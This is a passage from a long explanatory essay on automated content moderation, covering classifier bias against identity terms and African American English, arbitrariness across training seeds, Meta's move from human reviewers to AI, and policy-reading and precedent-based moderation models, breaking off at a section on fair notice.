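The problem persisted in 2024. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent about five million queries to moderation services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and to Perspective API, between March and August of that year. In one experiment they replaced a word for a minority with the matching word for the majority and kept the rest of the sentence the same. Sentences with "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average than their counterparts, which is enough to push many harmless posts over a threshold. But words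 for Latino people usually scored lower than the majority word.

Google's service did worst on sentences about certain groups. For example, it flagged 385 of 400 sentences about Jewish people. Only half were harmful, so it wrongly flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

The companies keep their training data private, so outsiders can't confirm the cause. But the imbalance that Dixon and colleagues found on Wikipedia also exists in newer datasets. In HateXplain, one of the collections used for the audit, raters had labelled 85% of the sentences containing the neutral identity words as hate speech. Any company that trained on similar data would risk teaching its classifier the same shortcut.

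### Dialect

Raters contribute to the bias against African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans use. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied two popular collections of rated tweets. They used each tweet's vocabulary to estimate how likely it was to be in the dialect. In one collection, this probability had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive".

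They then trained a classifier on each collection. The table shows how often each classifier wrongly flagged tweets that the raters had not put in that category.

| Training data | Wrong label | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 25,000 tweets | "Offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| About 100,000 tweets | "Abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |

The problem was not visible in the first classifier's overall accuracy, which was 94.3% on tweets in African American English and only 87.5% on the others. Because the classifier made so few mistakes, raters can have considered at most about 12% of the dialect tweets inoffensive (5.7 / 46.3). They labeled the rest "offensive", so a classifier could score well by flagging nearly everything in the dialect. The share labeled offensive was so high partly because the collection's creators had gathered tweets by searching for terms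 from a database of hate speech, some of which are ordinary words in the dialect.

The 46.3% probably understates the harm, because it covers only tweets that the raters had judged inoffensive. If raters wrongly called a friendly tweet offensive and the classifier agreed, the calculation treats the classifier's label as correct.

The raters had judged the text alone, without knowing who wrote it. Perspective, whose raters worked the same way, gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95% and "I saw him yesterday" 6%, although both mean the same thing to speakers of African American English. To test whether more information would help, Sap and colleagues had new raters judge 1,351 tweets. Of those who saw only the text, 42.5% said a tweet in African American English could offend someone. This fell to 33.1% among raters who were told the dialect and 30.1% among those asked to consider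 the author's likely race.

This suggests that some of the original labels were misreadings. But three-quarters of the raters were White, and some may have become more lenient to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment had no ratings from speakers of the dialect to show which answers were right.

*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found bias against the same dialect in classifiers trained on each of five sets of tweets. Both studies are old and used older kinds of classifier. In the 2024 tests of commercial services, Hartmann and colleagues attributed between 1% and 7% of each service's wrongful flags to dialect. This confirms that the problem still exists, but it doesn't show how often a speaker of the dialect loses a post, because the share depends on how many of the test posts were in dialect.

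### Reclaimed slurs, replies to hate, and hate without slurs

Some members of a group use a slur for that group among themselves, as a joke or a sign of belonging. People who oppose hate speech often quote it to object to it, which researchers call counterspeech. In both cases the words match those of a real attack, but the speaker and purpose differ. A rater who sees only a single post may not be able to tell these uses from an attack, and a classifier trained on such ratings will mostly learn to flag the words.

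To find out why the commercial services went wrong, Hartmann and colleagues read 928 posts that the services had flagged but raters had labeled harmless. Counterspeech made up 6–9% of each service's wrongful flags. Reclaimed slurs made up 10% for OpenAI and 6% for Amazon, but none for Google or Perspective. The researchers were unsure about 9–17% of the posts, and for 2–13% they decided that the post was hateful and the raters had mislabeled it, so some of the apparent mistakes in any such test are the raters' errors.

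The same confusion appears with ordinary tweets. In the *HateDay* sample of random tweets, Tonneau and colleagues found that the best models gave high hate scores to harmless tweets that mentioned hate speech, including one asking whether a political scientist had called Ukrainians "subhumans".

A classifier that relies on particular words also misses hate expressed without them, such as a claim that people's worth falls as their skin gets darker. The table compares the services' results on HateXplain, where most hate is explicit, with their results on SBIC, a collection that focuses on stereotypes and implied hate.

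| Service | HateXplain: harmless posts flagged | HateXplain: hateful posts missed | SBIC: harmless posts flagged | SBIC: hateful posts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 44% | 20% | 13% | 25% |
| Google | 77% | 4% | 50% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 61% | 10% | 32% | 42% |
| OpenAI | 41% | 9% | 9% | 53% |
| Perspective | 42% | 21% | 22% | 55% |

Every service missed more of the implied hate, and OpenAI's miss rate rose about sixfold. The researchers estimated how much each word contributed to a score and found that cheerful words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" helped hateful sentences pass.

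Part of the problem is where the threshold is set. On a third collection, of mostly machine-written implied hate, Perspective missed 75% of the hateful sentences and flagged only 1% of the harmless ones. Its AUROC was 0.83, so it ranked the sentences much better than its decisions suggest. A lower threshold would catch more of the hateful sentences, but it would also remove more counterspeech and more posts by gay people about their lives. A platform can use the threshold to choose which group bears more of the mistakes, but to reduce both kinds of mistake it needs a classifier that relies less on individual words.

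Rater disagreement also contributes to the misses. In *HateDay*, the three raters disagreed more often about the hateful tweets that the best models missed than about other hateful tweets. Hate based on politics was also over-represented among the misses in 10 of the 12 languages and countries.

### Languages and countries

The best public model for each language had an average precision of 23.1% across the five European languages in *HateDay* and 9.3% across Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. A shortage of training data outside Europe would not explain the individual results. English has by far the most data, but its score of 10.1% was about the same as Arabic's 10.2% and far below French's 37.7%.

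Performance seemed to depend more on whether the training data covered the right kinds of hate. Tonneau and colleagues measured how closely the groups studied in academic datasets matched the groups that people attacked on Twitter. This match had a correlation of 0.76 with performance, while the amount of labelled data had no significant correlation. Neither result is precise, because the comparison covered only 12 languages and countries. The shortage of political hate in academic datasets may explain the low score for English.

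Average precision can also make a classifier look worse just because hate is rarer. Random guessing scores about the share of tweets that are hateful, which was 1.7% for India and 0.4% for English. The best model scored 42.9% on Indian tweets and 10.1% on English ones, each about 25 times the score from guessing. Much of the gap between the two scores may therefore come from how common hate was in each sample.

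This has less effect on the results for human review. If moderators checked the 10% of tweets with the highest scores, they would find 70–90% of the hateful tweets in most of the languages and countries, but only 40% in Turkish. Perspective does not officially support Turkish, but it did better on it than any other model the researchers tried.

Local data can help a lot. A classifier built for Nigeria scored 30.9% on Nigerian tweets, compared with 8.6% for Perspective. It had an advantage, because the *HateDay* raters' guidelines drew on the definition of hate its creators had used. But a platform should want the people who produce its training data and the people who judge the results to share a standard.

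These were public models from 2024, and the prompted ones were small. Platforms have stronger private systems and can use information such as a user's history. But outsiders can't test those systems on random posts, so the public evidence doesn't show how far platforms have closed the gaps.

### Equally good models that disagree

A person can also lose a post for no reason anyone could explain, because training begins with some random choices, including the initial values of some of the model's parameters and the order of the training examples. A number called the random seed determines these choices, and two seeds can produce classifiers that are equally accurate overall but make mistakes on different posts.

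In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the same language model 40 times on the same toxicity data, changing only the random seed. They kept the 35 versions that performed about as well as a popular published model. For 34% of the test texts, at least two of the 35 versions disagreed about whether the text was toxic.

That figure partly reflects the number of versions, since each extra version is another chance to find a disagreement. Two versions chosen at random disagreed on 8.3% of texts, which is a more useful figure for a platform that has to pick one. When versions disagreed about a text, they typically split about 86% to 14%. The test texts were also unusually hard. The published model classified only 58–68% of them correctly in three of the four collections, so versions would probably disagree much less about ordinary posts.

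The versions conflicted more often on texts that had divided human raters, but they also conflicted on some that raters had judged unanimously. They conflicted on about 35% of texts attacking LGBTQ people, compared with about 30% of those attacking women or men.

Gomez and colleagues compare this to a judge who decides cases by tossing a coin, and argue that it violates people's right to a fair procedure even when the result is correct. Given the 86–14 split, the coin would be heavily weighted in most cases. Chance also affects users of human-run forums, since the outcome may depend on which moderator is on duty. But a moderator can usually give a reason for the decision, which others can dispute, while nobody can justify a removal by citing the random seed.

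Using a single model also changes how mistakes are distributed. Suppose one in ten of a platform's reviewers would wrongly delete a certain joke. If a thousand people post it, about a hundred will lose their posts. A single classifier will delete all thousand or none. Over many jokes it could have the same error rate as the reviewers, but people whose humour it misclassifies will lose posts repeatedly.

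A platform can reduce the role of chance by training several versions of the system and taking a majority vote, or by having people review the posts on which the versions disagree. Otherwise, each retraining can change the results by chance, and a kind of post that the system allowed last month may not be allowed today, even though nobody has changed the standard.

### Old standards and circular data

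Platforms have to retrain eventually, because language and manners change. Suppose 80% of posts containing a certain word were insults when raters judged them. If the group the word insulted then adopts it and the share falls to 30%, the old classifier will still score these posts at around 0.8. It will also miss any slur invented after the ratings. People who want to break the rules learn to avoid whatever a classifier catches, so it tends to miss more over time.

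Researchers have measured this drift far less than the other failures. *HateDay* covers a single day, and the studies of Reddit removals mostly used training and test comments from the same months. A platform could measure drift by asking current members to judge two sets of posts every few months, one new and one that earlier raters had judged. If they judge the old posts differently from the earlier raters, the standard has changed. If they agree with the earlier raters but the classifier does badly on the new posts, the language has probably changed.

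Retraining on the platform's own recent decisions is cheaper, but it can make existing mistakes permanent. Suppose 200 of 1,000 posts containing a reclaimed slur break the standard, and a classifier removes all 200 along with 300 harmless posts. Some users appeal, and moderators restore 30 of the harmless posts. The platform's records now show 470 violations among the 1,000 posts, so the next classifier learns that such posts are violations 47% of the time, when the true figure is 20%.

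Misses feed back into training in the same way. When the classifier leaves veiled hate up, the platform records it as acceptable, and the next version learns to accept it with more confidence. If the platform also tests the new classifier on these records, the results will look excellent, because the test measures agreement with the old classifier's decisions.

This loop is a prediction from how training works, and its size on real platforms is unknown. Sap and colleagues measured one part of it by showing that classifiers learn raters' bias against a dialect and apply it to new tweets. A platform can break the loop by regularly having people judge a random sample of posts without seeing the software's decisions, but it must keep enough skilled people to do this.

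### Meta's move from reviewers to AI

Meta is reducing human review while it introduces new AI systems. In May 2026 it announced 8,000 job cuts, including some on the teams that handle hate speech and harassment, according to APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*. APC argues that people in the Global South will suffer most, because Meta's past failures there have let online abuse turn into persecution offline.

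In November, several Meta employees told the Guardian's Aisha Down that mass layoffs had accompanied the move to AI (quoted in Heer, 2026, *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*). One said that some moderation teams had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. The same employee had taken a problem to particular teams and found that they no longer existed, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian of AI Moderation Concerns* (2026). The employees' complaints about wrongful removals, nuance and languages other than English match the weaknesses that researchers had found in older systems.

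An outside count is consistent with this but hard to interpret. Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, according to bdnews24.com's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). The monthly rate rose about sixfold. But more people may have reported takedowns to the group, and the count doesn't show how many of the accounts had broken Meta's rules.

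Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people "when enforcing against violating content" and found 10% more of the real violations, according to Harrison Dupré. Its statement doesn't define a mistake, and the definition makes a large difference. Suppose reviewers judge 10,000 posts, of which 1,000 are violations. They find 800 of these and wrongly remove 100 other posts. Two very different AI systems would fit Meta's figures:

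| | Violations found | Violations missed | Wrongful removals | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 800 | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| AI, if "mistakes" means wrongful removals | 880 | 120 | 87 | 207 |
| AI, if "mistakes" means all wrong decisions | 880 | 120 | 141 | 261 |

In the last row, the AI makes 13% fewer mistakes in total than people do but removes 41% more harmless posts. Meta's wording suggests that it meant wrongful removals but does not make this certain.

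The figures are also averages. Suppose that reviewers get 10% of decisions wrong in every language, and that 90% of the test posts are in English. An AI system that gets 8% wrong in English and 15% wrong in other languages would have an overall error rate of 8.7%, which is 13% lower than the reviewers'. Mistakes would fall for English speakers but rise by 50% for everyone else, so Meta and its employees would both be right.

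### A mistake compared with what?

To count mistakes, Meta must compare each decision with a correct answer, and for a disputed post that answer is another human judgement. It might come from a senior reviewer, a panel or the people who write the policy. These judges can differ a lot from ordinary raters. In the chatbot safety data, experts disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of conversations.

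Errors in the reference answers used to test moderation can favour an AI system over human reviewers. Suppose the reference answers are wrong for 5% of posts, and reviewers are wrong about 10%, independently of the reference. The reviewers will disagree with the reference on 14% of posts. Suppose also that an AI system has learned from the same people who supply the reference answers, and is wrong about 12% of posts, including all those the reference gets wrong. It will disagree with the reference on only 7%. The test would show the AI making half as many mistakes as the reviewers, although it makes more.

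When well-informed judges split six to four over a post, calling either decision a mistake just means siding with one group. Meta could settle such cases by letting its policy writers decide, since it is their policy. But it would then be measuring how well the software matches the policy writers' judgments, which supports a narrower claim than that the software makes fewer mistakes than people.

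The employees' evidence has the opposite weakness. Staff hear about the cases that went badly wrong, so they can describe the kinds of mistakes the software makes, but not how often it makes them or whether the reviewers it replaced made fewer.

Meta could easily collect data that would settle much of the dispute. It could have the AI and ordinary reviewers independently judge the same random samples of posts in each language. Several experts who speak the language would then judge each post with its full context, without knowing the earlier decisions. Meta could report wrongful removals and missed violations separately, with one set of figures for posts the experts agreed on and another for posts they disagreed on. Outside researchers would need access to some of the posts to check the experts' judgments.

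If 10% of reviewers' removals are wrong and the AI's error rate is 13% lower, a study would need about 8,000 removals by each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in one language. Misses are rarer, so measuring them would require a separate, larger sample of posts that stayed up. A company that handles hundreds of billions of items a quarter can easily find enough posts. Keeping enough expert reviewers in every language would be harder, since its employees say those jobs are among the ones it is cutting.

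## Can a model that reads a written policy do without ratings?

A language model can apply a policy it has never seen before, so a platform no longer has to collect thousands of ratings before it starts moderating. It still needs some ratings, because it can only find out whether the model applies the policy correctly by comparing the model's decisions with those of people who understand the policy. Developers also use people's judgements to train these models.

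### The case for writing the standard down

A classifier trained on ratings stores its standard as millions of numbers that nobody can interpret. Suppose the cycling forum instead gives a language model a written policy: "Remove insults, except friendly teasing between members who know each other." Members can read this policy and argue about it. If the moderator decides the teasing has gone too far, he can delete the exception, and the model will apply the stricter rule to the next post. Changing a classifier would require new ratings and another round of training.

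A written policy also covers things that have never happened on the forum. If members start selling stolen bikes there, the moderator has no past removals for software to learn from, but he can describe the problem in a sentence. Writing the standard down restores the advantage Kaplow found in rules, because people can check what is allowed before they post.

### How gpt-oss-safeguard works

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that anyone may download and modify. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a developer gives the model a policy and a post or conversation to judge. The model writes out its reasoning about how the policy applies, then gives its decision. If the reasoning shows that the model has misunderstood a word, the developer can reword the policy and try again.

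The models are an open version of Safety Reasoner, a tool OpenAI built for its own use. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner on policies and content, rewarding it when it matched the correct judgements of human experts. The training therefore relied on human ratings, but they taught the model to apply whatever policy it receives instead of a single standard.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives results on three tests. In the first, the model received several policies at once and got credit only if its answer was right under every one. The second used moderation data that OpenAI published in 2022, and the third used ToxicChat, a set of messages that people sent to a chatbot.

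| Model | Right under every policy | 2022 data, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 0.829 | 0.793 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 0.828 | 0.813 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2% | 0.798 | 0.810 |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the extra training | 32.5% | 0.804 | 0.767 |
| gpt-oss-20b, without the extra training | 32.1% | 0.787 | 0.759 |

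The scores in the first column look worse than they are because an item counts as correct only if the model gets every policy right. If each item came with ten policies and mistakes were independent, a model that was right 92.6% of the time on each policy would get everything right for only 46% of items. The extra training raised the first-column scores by 12 to 14 points, but raised F1 on the public data by only 3 to 4 points.

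OpenAI describes two limits of gpt-oss-safeguard. A classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can make better decisions, so it may be worth building one for the more complex risks. Reasoning about every post also takes too much time and computing power for a large platform. OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers first and uses Safety Reasoner only on the content they flag. Even so, safety reasoning took up to 16% of all the computing power in some of its launches.

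Several newer models are built for speed. Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026), in *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*, describe a 1.7-billion-parameter model that reads a policy and scores a post on several categories in one pass, fast enough for live chat. Nvidia's model in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) also accepts a custom policy, and developers can choose between an immediate verdict and one that follows written reasoning. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, trained a small model to do most of its reasoning in ten internal steps that it never writes out, which made it about 11 times faster than a similar model that reasons in words.

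### Written rules against past decisions on Bluesky

Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, compared written policies with examples. They collected 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, including 1,000 chosen at random. Two researchers judged each post by Bluesky's published categories, and a third settled their disagreements. The researchers found violations in 27 of the 1,000 random posts.

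Given Bluesky's full policy, Google's Gemini 3.5 found about 18 of the 27 violations and wrongly flagged about 15 other posts, for an F1 of 0.60. Bluesky's own moderation system found about three and wrongly flagged none, for an F1 of 0.22. The researchers then replaced the policy with about 100 example posts, most of them violations that Bluesky had labelled. Gemini's F1 was 0.59, which is not a meaningful difference with so few violations. But each decision cost about three times as much with the examples, for both Gemini and GPT-5.6.

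The written policy therefore did the same job for less money. However, the researchers had judged the posts by the policy's definitions, which gives an advantage to a model that reads them. The examples reflected Bluesky's practice, which the researchers disagreed with on 16% of the labelled posts they checked. Examples might do better where moderators' decisions count as the correct answers, as in the earlier tests on subreddits, where stated rules did not help on average.

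The policy also had to be detailed. Adding precise definitions and exceptions to a bare list of categories roughly halved the number of random posts that models flagged, and raised F1 by up to 25%. Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators follow, so the researchers took these details from Hive, the company whose software does some of Bluesky's labelling. Even when a platform has a written policy, it may not disclose all of the standard it enforces.

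### What fills the gaps in a policy

If the cycling forum's whole policy is "Be civil", a model that reads it must still decide whether "You absolute idiot. Never change" is civil. The policy doesn't settle this, so the answer depends on the model's earlier training. The model learned how people use the word "civil" from a huge amount of text, and its developers then adjusted it with human ratings, often by the reward-model method. The people who gave those ratings had probably never heard of the forum. The forum doesn't have to collect its own ratings, but it still relies on theirs without knowing what they were.

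Hu gave several small models the same instruction to flag unsafe content. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items, while OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of the harmful ones. Because the instruction was the same, the difference in their errors must have come from the models.

A long policy reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Majumdar and colleagues gave the entire Bluesky policy to two models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, and asked each to cite the rules behind its decisions. The models usually agreed, but Gemma often labelled a post "rude" where Qwen labelled it safe. In those cases, Gemma tended to cite the definition of rudeness and Qwen the exceptions to it. Two of the researchers reviewed the models' disagreements to decide which model was right, and they barely agreed with each other (kappa = 0.27). The policy seems to have left these cases unresolved, so the models decided them differently.

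A model can also ignore a clear policy. Li and colleagues took conversations that broke a rule, deleted that rule from the policy so that the conversations were allowed, and asked the model to judge again. Qwen3-4B, a small general model, correctly changed its verdict 64% of the time, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a model trained specifically to apply custom policies, did so only 36% of the time. It was apparently reacting to content that usually breaks rules, even when this policy had no rule against it. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) describes the same failure with images. Models could often spot a risky picture but did not reliably change their verdict when the policy changed.

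This is a serious problem for a community with unusual standards. A recovery forum that allows frank talk about drugs could say so in its policy, but a model that has learned to treat drug talk as a violation could still remove those posts.

In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) designed a training method to prevent this. They wrote strict, moderate and permissive policies on the same subject, then trained a model on the same posts under all of them. A post could violate one policy and be acceptable under another, so the model had to use the policy and could not succeed just by learning what hate speech usually looks like. On the researchers' own test data, the 9-billion-parameter model scored an F1 of 0.91 for hate speech and 0.90 for toxicity, compared with 0.87 and 0.75 for GPT-4o, a much larger model that is now old. Its score for harassment was lower, at 0.73.

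The method works only with policies clear enough that people who apply them separately give nearly the same answers. Chakrabarti and colleagues required an F1 of at least 0.9 between readers. They explain that if the policy is vague, a model can do well in training by relying on general cultural ideas of what is offensive, which they wanted to stop models from doing. So the method does little for a forum whose moderators can recognize a bad comment but can't state their standard precisely.

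### When a rewrite changes the decision

If a model understands a policy, rewriting the policy without changing its meaning should not change the model's decisions. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, using records of AI agents at work, such as an agent handling a request to run code. Each model read a safety policy and decided whether the agent had behaved safely. The researchers then rewrote the policy in three ways, and three people checked that the meaning had stayed the same.

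Models sometimes change their answer even when given the same prompt again. The researchers measured how often this happened and subtracted that rate, so the last three columns show only the changes beyond it, in percentage points.

| Model | Changed with an identical prompt | Sentences restructured | Synonyms | Exceptions moved to the front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.3 | −0.6 | 2.7 |
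| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.5 | 1.1 | 6.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 1.2 | 0.6 | 9.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 10.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.8 |

The first four are small, cheap models of the kind a platform might run on every post. Moving the exceptions to the front changed an extra 9% of DeepSeek's decisions, although the policy still contained every rule and exception. Rewriting didn't affect GPT-5.6-sol, the strongest model in the test, so this weakness may fade as models improve. But GPT-5.6-sol still gave conflicting decisions on identical prompts 6.3% of the time.

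When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, between 32% and 71% of the models' decisions changed, nearly all from "unsafe" to "safe". The models were clearly reading the policy, with some noise, so these results don't support the researchers' conclusion that models react about as strongly to meaningless rewrites as to real changes in policy. The noise would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately chose ambiguous records for half of the sample from their main source, where only about 10% of records are ambiguous.

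Earlier evidence from moderation itself is similar. In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) wrote the same policy in several styles and tested GPT-4o-mini with each on requests that people had typed into a music service to create playlists. A version with headings and bullet points gave the highest accuracy and a wordy version the lowest. A concise version and one with altered punctuation gave almost equal accuracy, at 78.97% and 78.90%, but the model made different mistakes with each. A platform that tidied its policy's punctuation would see almost no change in overall accuracy, but some users' requests would start to fail and others to succeed.

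The order of the rules can also affect accuracy. When Li and colleagues shuffled the rules, DynaGuard's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%, while the version of Qwen that reasons first stayed at about 77%.

Chakrabarti and colleagues used this sensitivity to find vague rules. They had a language model reword a policy, used an AI moderation tool to label the same posts under both versions, and read only the posts whose labels differed. These posts usually revealed a word that needed defining. They revised the policy and repeated the process until the two versions produced almost identical labels. The method saved them from reading most of the posts, but it cannot catch a mistake that both versions produce.

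### Why a platform must still test with ratings

Agreement between two wordings of a policy doesn't show that either matches what its writers meant. Palla and colleagues point out that a platform has to check this indirectly, by comparing the model's decisions with human labels or expert judgements. The model's written reasoning is not enough, as OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the policy it was asked to interpret.

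Testing takes far fewer ratings than training. If the policy's writers judge 400 posts and the model agrees with them on 90%, the true rate on similar posts is probably between 87% and 93%. Because violations are rare, the writers should also judge a separate sample of posts that the model flagged or that other members reported. They would need to repeat the test whenever they changed the model or the wording, and to set aside some test posts that nobody used to revise the policy. If the writers disagree with each other about many posts, they should rewrite the policy before they conclude that the model is at fault.

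### Judging by precedent

When moderators can't put their standard into words, a model can compare each new post with posts they have already judged, much as a court looks to earlier cases. Quan Ze Chen and Amy Zhang proposed this in 2023 and called it case law grounding. Before judging a new case, a person or a language model sees the most relevant past cases and the community's decisions on them. In Chen and Zhang's tests, these precedents brought the decisions of both people and language models closer to the community's.

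Meta's researchers used the idea in Class-RAG. *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a fine-tuned classifier that also receives similar safe and unsafe examples from a library. If the classifier makes a mistake, staff can change its behaviour immediately by adding an example to the library, without retraining it.

Lu and colleagues, most of whom work at the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu, went further and let the precedents decide by vote. Their system, CaseLaw, works in four steps:

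1. A language model summarises the new post in a fixed format, which includes its main claim, its topic and the exact phrases that might break a rule.
2. The system converts the summary into an embedding and finds the 16 most similar cases in its library.
3. A case votes only if its similarity to the new post reaches that case's own threshold. The researchers set high thresholds for cases whose meaning is subtle, so that these vote only on close matches.
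4. The decision with the most votes wins. If no case qualifies, the post goes to a person.

Suppose someone on the cycling forum writes "You total muppet, don't ever change", and the library holds only four cases:

| Past comment | Similarity | Threshold | Moderator's decision | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You absolute idiot. Never change." | 0.93 | 0.80 | Keep | Keep |
| "Lost on a ring road? You muppet." | 0.86 | 0.80 | Keep | Keep |
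| "You idiot, sell the bike." | 0.84 | 0.80 | Remove | Remove |
| "Nobody asked you, moron." | 0.78 | 0.85 | Remove | None |

The comment stays up by two votes to one, and the moderator can see exactly which decisions led to this.

The researchers collected 50,000 posts about conflict between men and women, and 20 expert moderators sorted them into four levels of risk. The researchers put 40,000 of the posts in the library, used 5,000 to set the thresholds and tested the methods on the other 5,000. They then added exceptions to the policy, which changed the correct answer for a fifth of the posts, and tested the methods again. The table gives each method's average recall over the four levels. Precision was nearly the same in every case.

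| Method | Original policy | Revised policy |
|---|---|---|
| Language model given the policy | 49.8% | 46.1% |
| Language model given examples with their old labels | 64.9% | 53.8% |
| Fine-tuned model | 76.6% | 65.6% |
| Class-RAG | 78.6% | 66.1% |
| CaseLaw | 83.9% | 82.8% |

The first column is the better comparison of methods because no policy had changed yet. Examples of any kind beat the policy alone by a wide margin, whereas Majumdar and colleagues found that rules and examples tied on Bluesky. The language model here was fairly small, and grading subtle hostility on a four-level scale from a definition is harder than recognising pornography from one. The moderators may also have drawn the lines between levels in ways that were not written in the policy.

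CaseLaw has a large lead in the second column partly because the researchers updated the labels in its library after the policy changed. That library held 40,000 posts that experts had judged, although Lu and colleagues call the system training-free. If the changes were spread evenly, about 8,000 of those posts needed new labels. A platform using a policy-reading model could have tried to make the same change by adding a few sentences to the prompt.

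The choice of precedents also matters. On Bluesky, showing a model the past violations most similar to a post worked much worse than showing it typical ones, because the similar examples led it to flag too many posts, especially as rude. Nearly all the examples were violations, so the model saw a harmless joke alongside offensive posts that resembled it. CaseLaw's library includes many acceptable posts, and Lu and colleagues advise balancing the numbers of acceptable and violating posts. To use this method well, a community therefore needs a record of what its moderators approved as well as what they removed.

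### Turning past decisions into a draft rule

A platform can also use its examples to write a policy. In 2024 Findeis and colleagues published a method for this called Inverse Constitutional AI, which starts from preference pairs:

1. A language model looks at each pair and suggests rules that could explain why people preferred one item.
2. Software groups similar suggestions and keeps one from each group.
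3. The model applies each remaining rule to the pairs, and the researchers count how often it picks the item that people preferred.
4. The rules with the best record become the policy.

The researchers tested the inferred policy by giving it to a language model and checking how well the model reproduced the original preferences. The policy helped most when those preferences went against the model's usual choices, as when the researchers had deliberately reversed the preferences. For ordinary preferences, the model already chose well without the policy. This suggests that the method would be most useful to communities with unusual standards.

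The four decisions from the cycling forum show how this works and how it can fail. The first two comments, which were kept, were between friends, and the last two, which were removed, were between strangers. Pairing each kept comment with each removed one gives four preference pairs. "Remove name-calling" can't explain any of these pairs, because all four comments call somebody a name. "Remove name-calling unless the two members know each other" explains all four pairs, so it becomes the draft policy.

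A month later, the man who got lost causes a crash on a club ride that puts another rider in hospital. He posts an apology, and the friend who once teased him replies, "You absolute idiot. Never change," but this time she means it as an insult. The draft rule allows the comment because the two friends have known each other for ten years, but the moderator deletes it.

The moderator had always cared about whether the insult was a joke, not about friendship in itself. In all four earlier cases the friends were joking and the strangers were not, so "unless it is meant in fun" would have explained his decisions equally well. No method could have determined from those cases which of the two rules was correct. CaseLaw would probably also have kept the comment, because its wording exactly matches that of a comment the moderator once allowed.

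But the moderator can read the draft rule, which is an advantage over a classifier with the same fault. If someone had asked him whether friends may always insult each other, he would probably have said no and corrected the rule before the crash. A platform that infers rules should therefore show them to its moderators, along with invented cases where the competing rules give different results.

Software can also draft a policy without examples. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches the web and organises what it finds into rules. Its policies worked better than bare definitions, and in several areas they were competitive with expert-written sections. This could save a new forum a lot of work, but the rules come from other people's standards, so the forum can't learn from them what its own members accept.

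### Which approach suits which task

Policy-reading models suit rules that people already apply consistently, such as bans on selling drugs or revealing home addresses. They are especially suitable when the rules change often or the platform has few examples. They also suit cases in which a moderator wants to see reasons, though the model's written reasons may not be accurate.

A trained classifier is still a good choice for a stable category with a lot of traffic and plenty of reliable labels. Developers who have policy-reading models still build fixed ones. In November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a dedicated classifier for images of child sexual abuse, a category whose definition rarely changes. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) describes a moderation model that judges conversations without being given a policy.

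A model trained to read policies does not always moderate better than a general model. Mistral's Shieldstral, which is designed to accept any policy, flagged 34% of a random sample of Bluesky posts, though under 3% broke the rules. Mistral's general model flagged about 10%. A platform should test both kinds of model on its own posts before choosing.

For standards that moderators can apply but not explain, the evidence favours precedents, though it comes mainly from one company's test of its own system on one subject. The method also needs a large library of precedents that people keep up to date, and the cycling forum has too few decisions for that. The forum would do better to infer a draft rule, have the moderator correct it, and give a language model the corrected rule and a few of his hardest cases. The model could then handle the obvious insults and leave the teasing to him.

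## Who may set a standard that nobody has written down?

Suppose the cycling forum never writes its rule down and installs a classifier trained on outsiders' ratings. The classifier deletes "You absolute idiot. Never change." The woman who wrote it asks what she did wrong, and the moderator can only tell her that the comment scored 0.83, above the threshold of 0.8. She doesn't know what to avoid next time, and she can't argue that the classifier misapplied a rule, because it didn't apply one.

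She objects that people should be able to find out what is forbidden before they act, which lawyers call fair notice, and to challenge a decision afterwards. A standard that exists only in a model's parameters makes both difficult. Brandes (2026) argues in *Record Sufficiency*, a study of what institutions should record about their decisions, that nobody can contest a rule the institution never recorded. Members can learn some unwritten standards by watching what a moderator does, but this works less well when software deletes comments within seconds, before anyone else sees them.

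### Do written rules give better notice?

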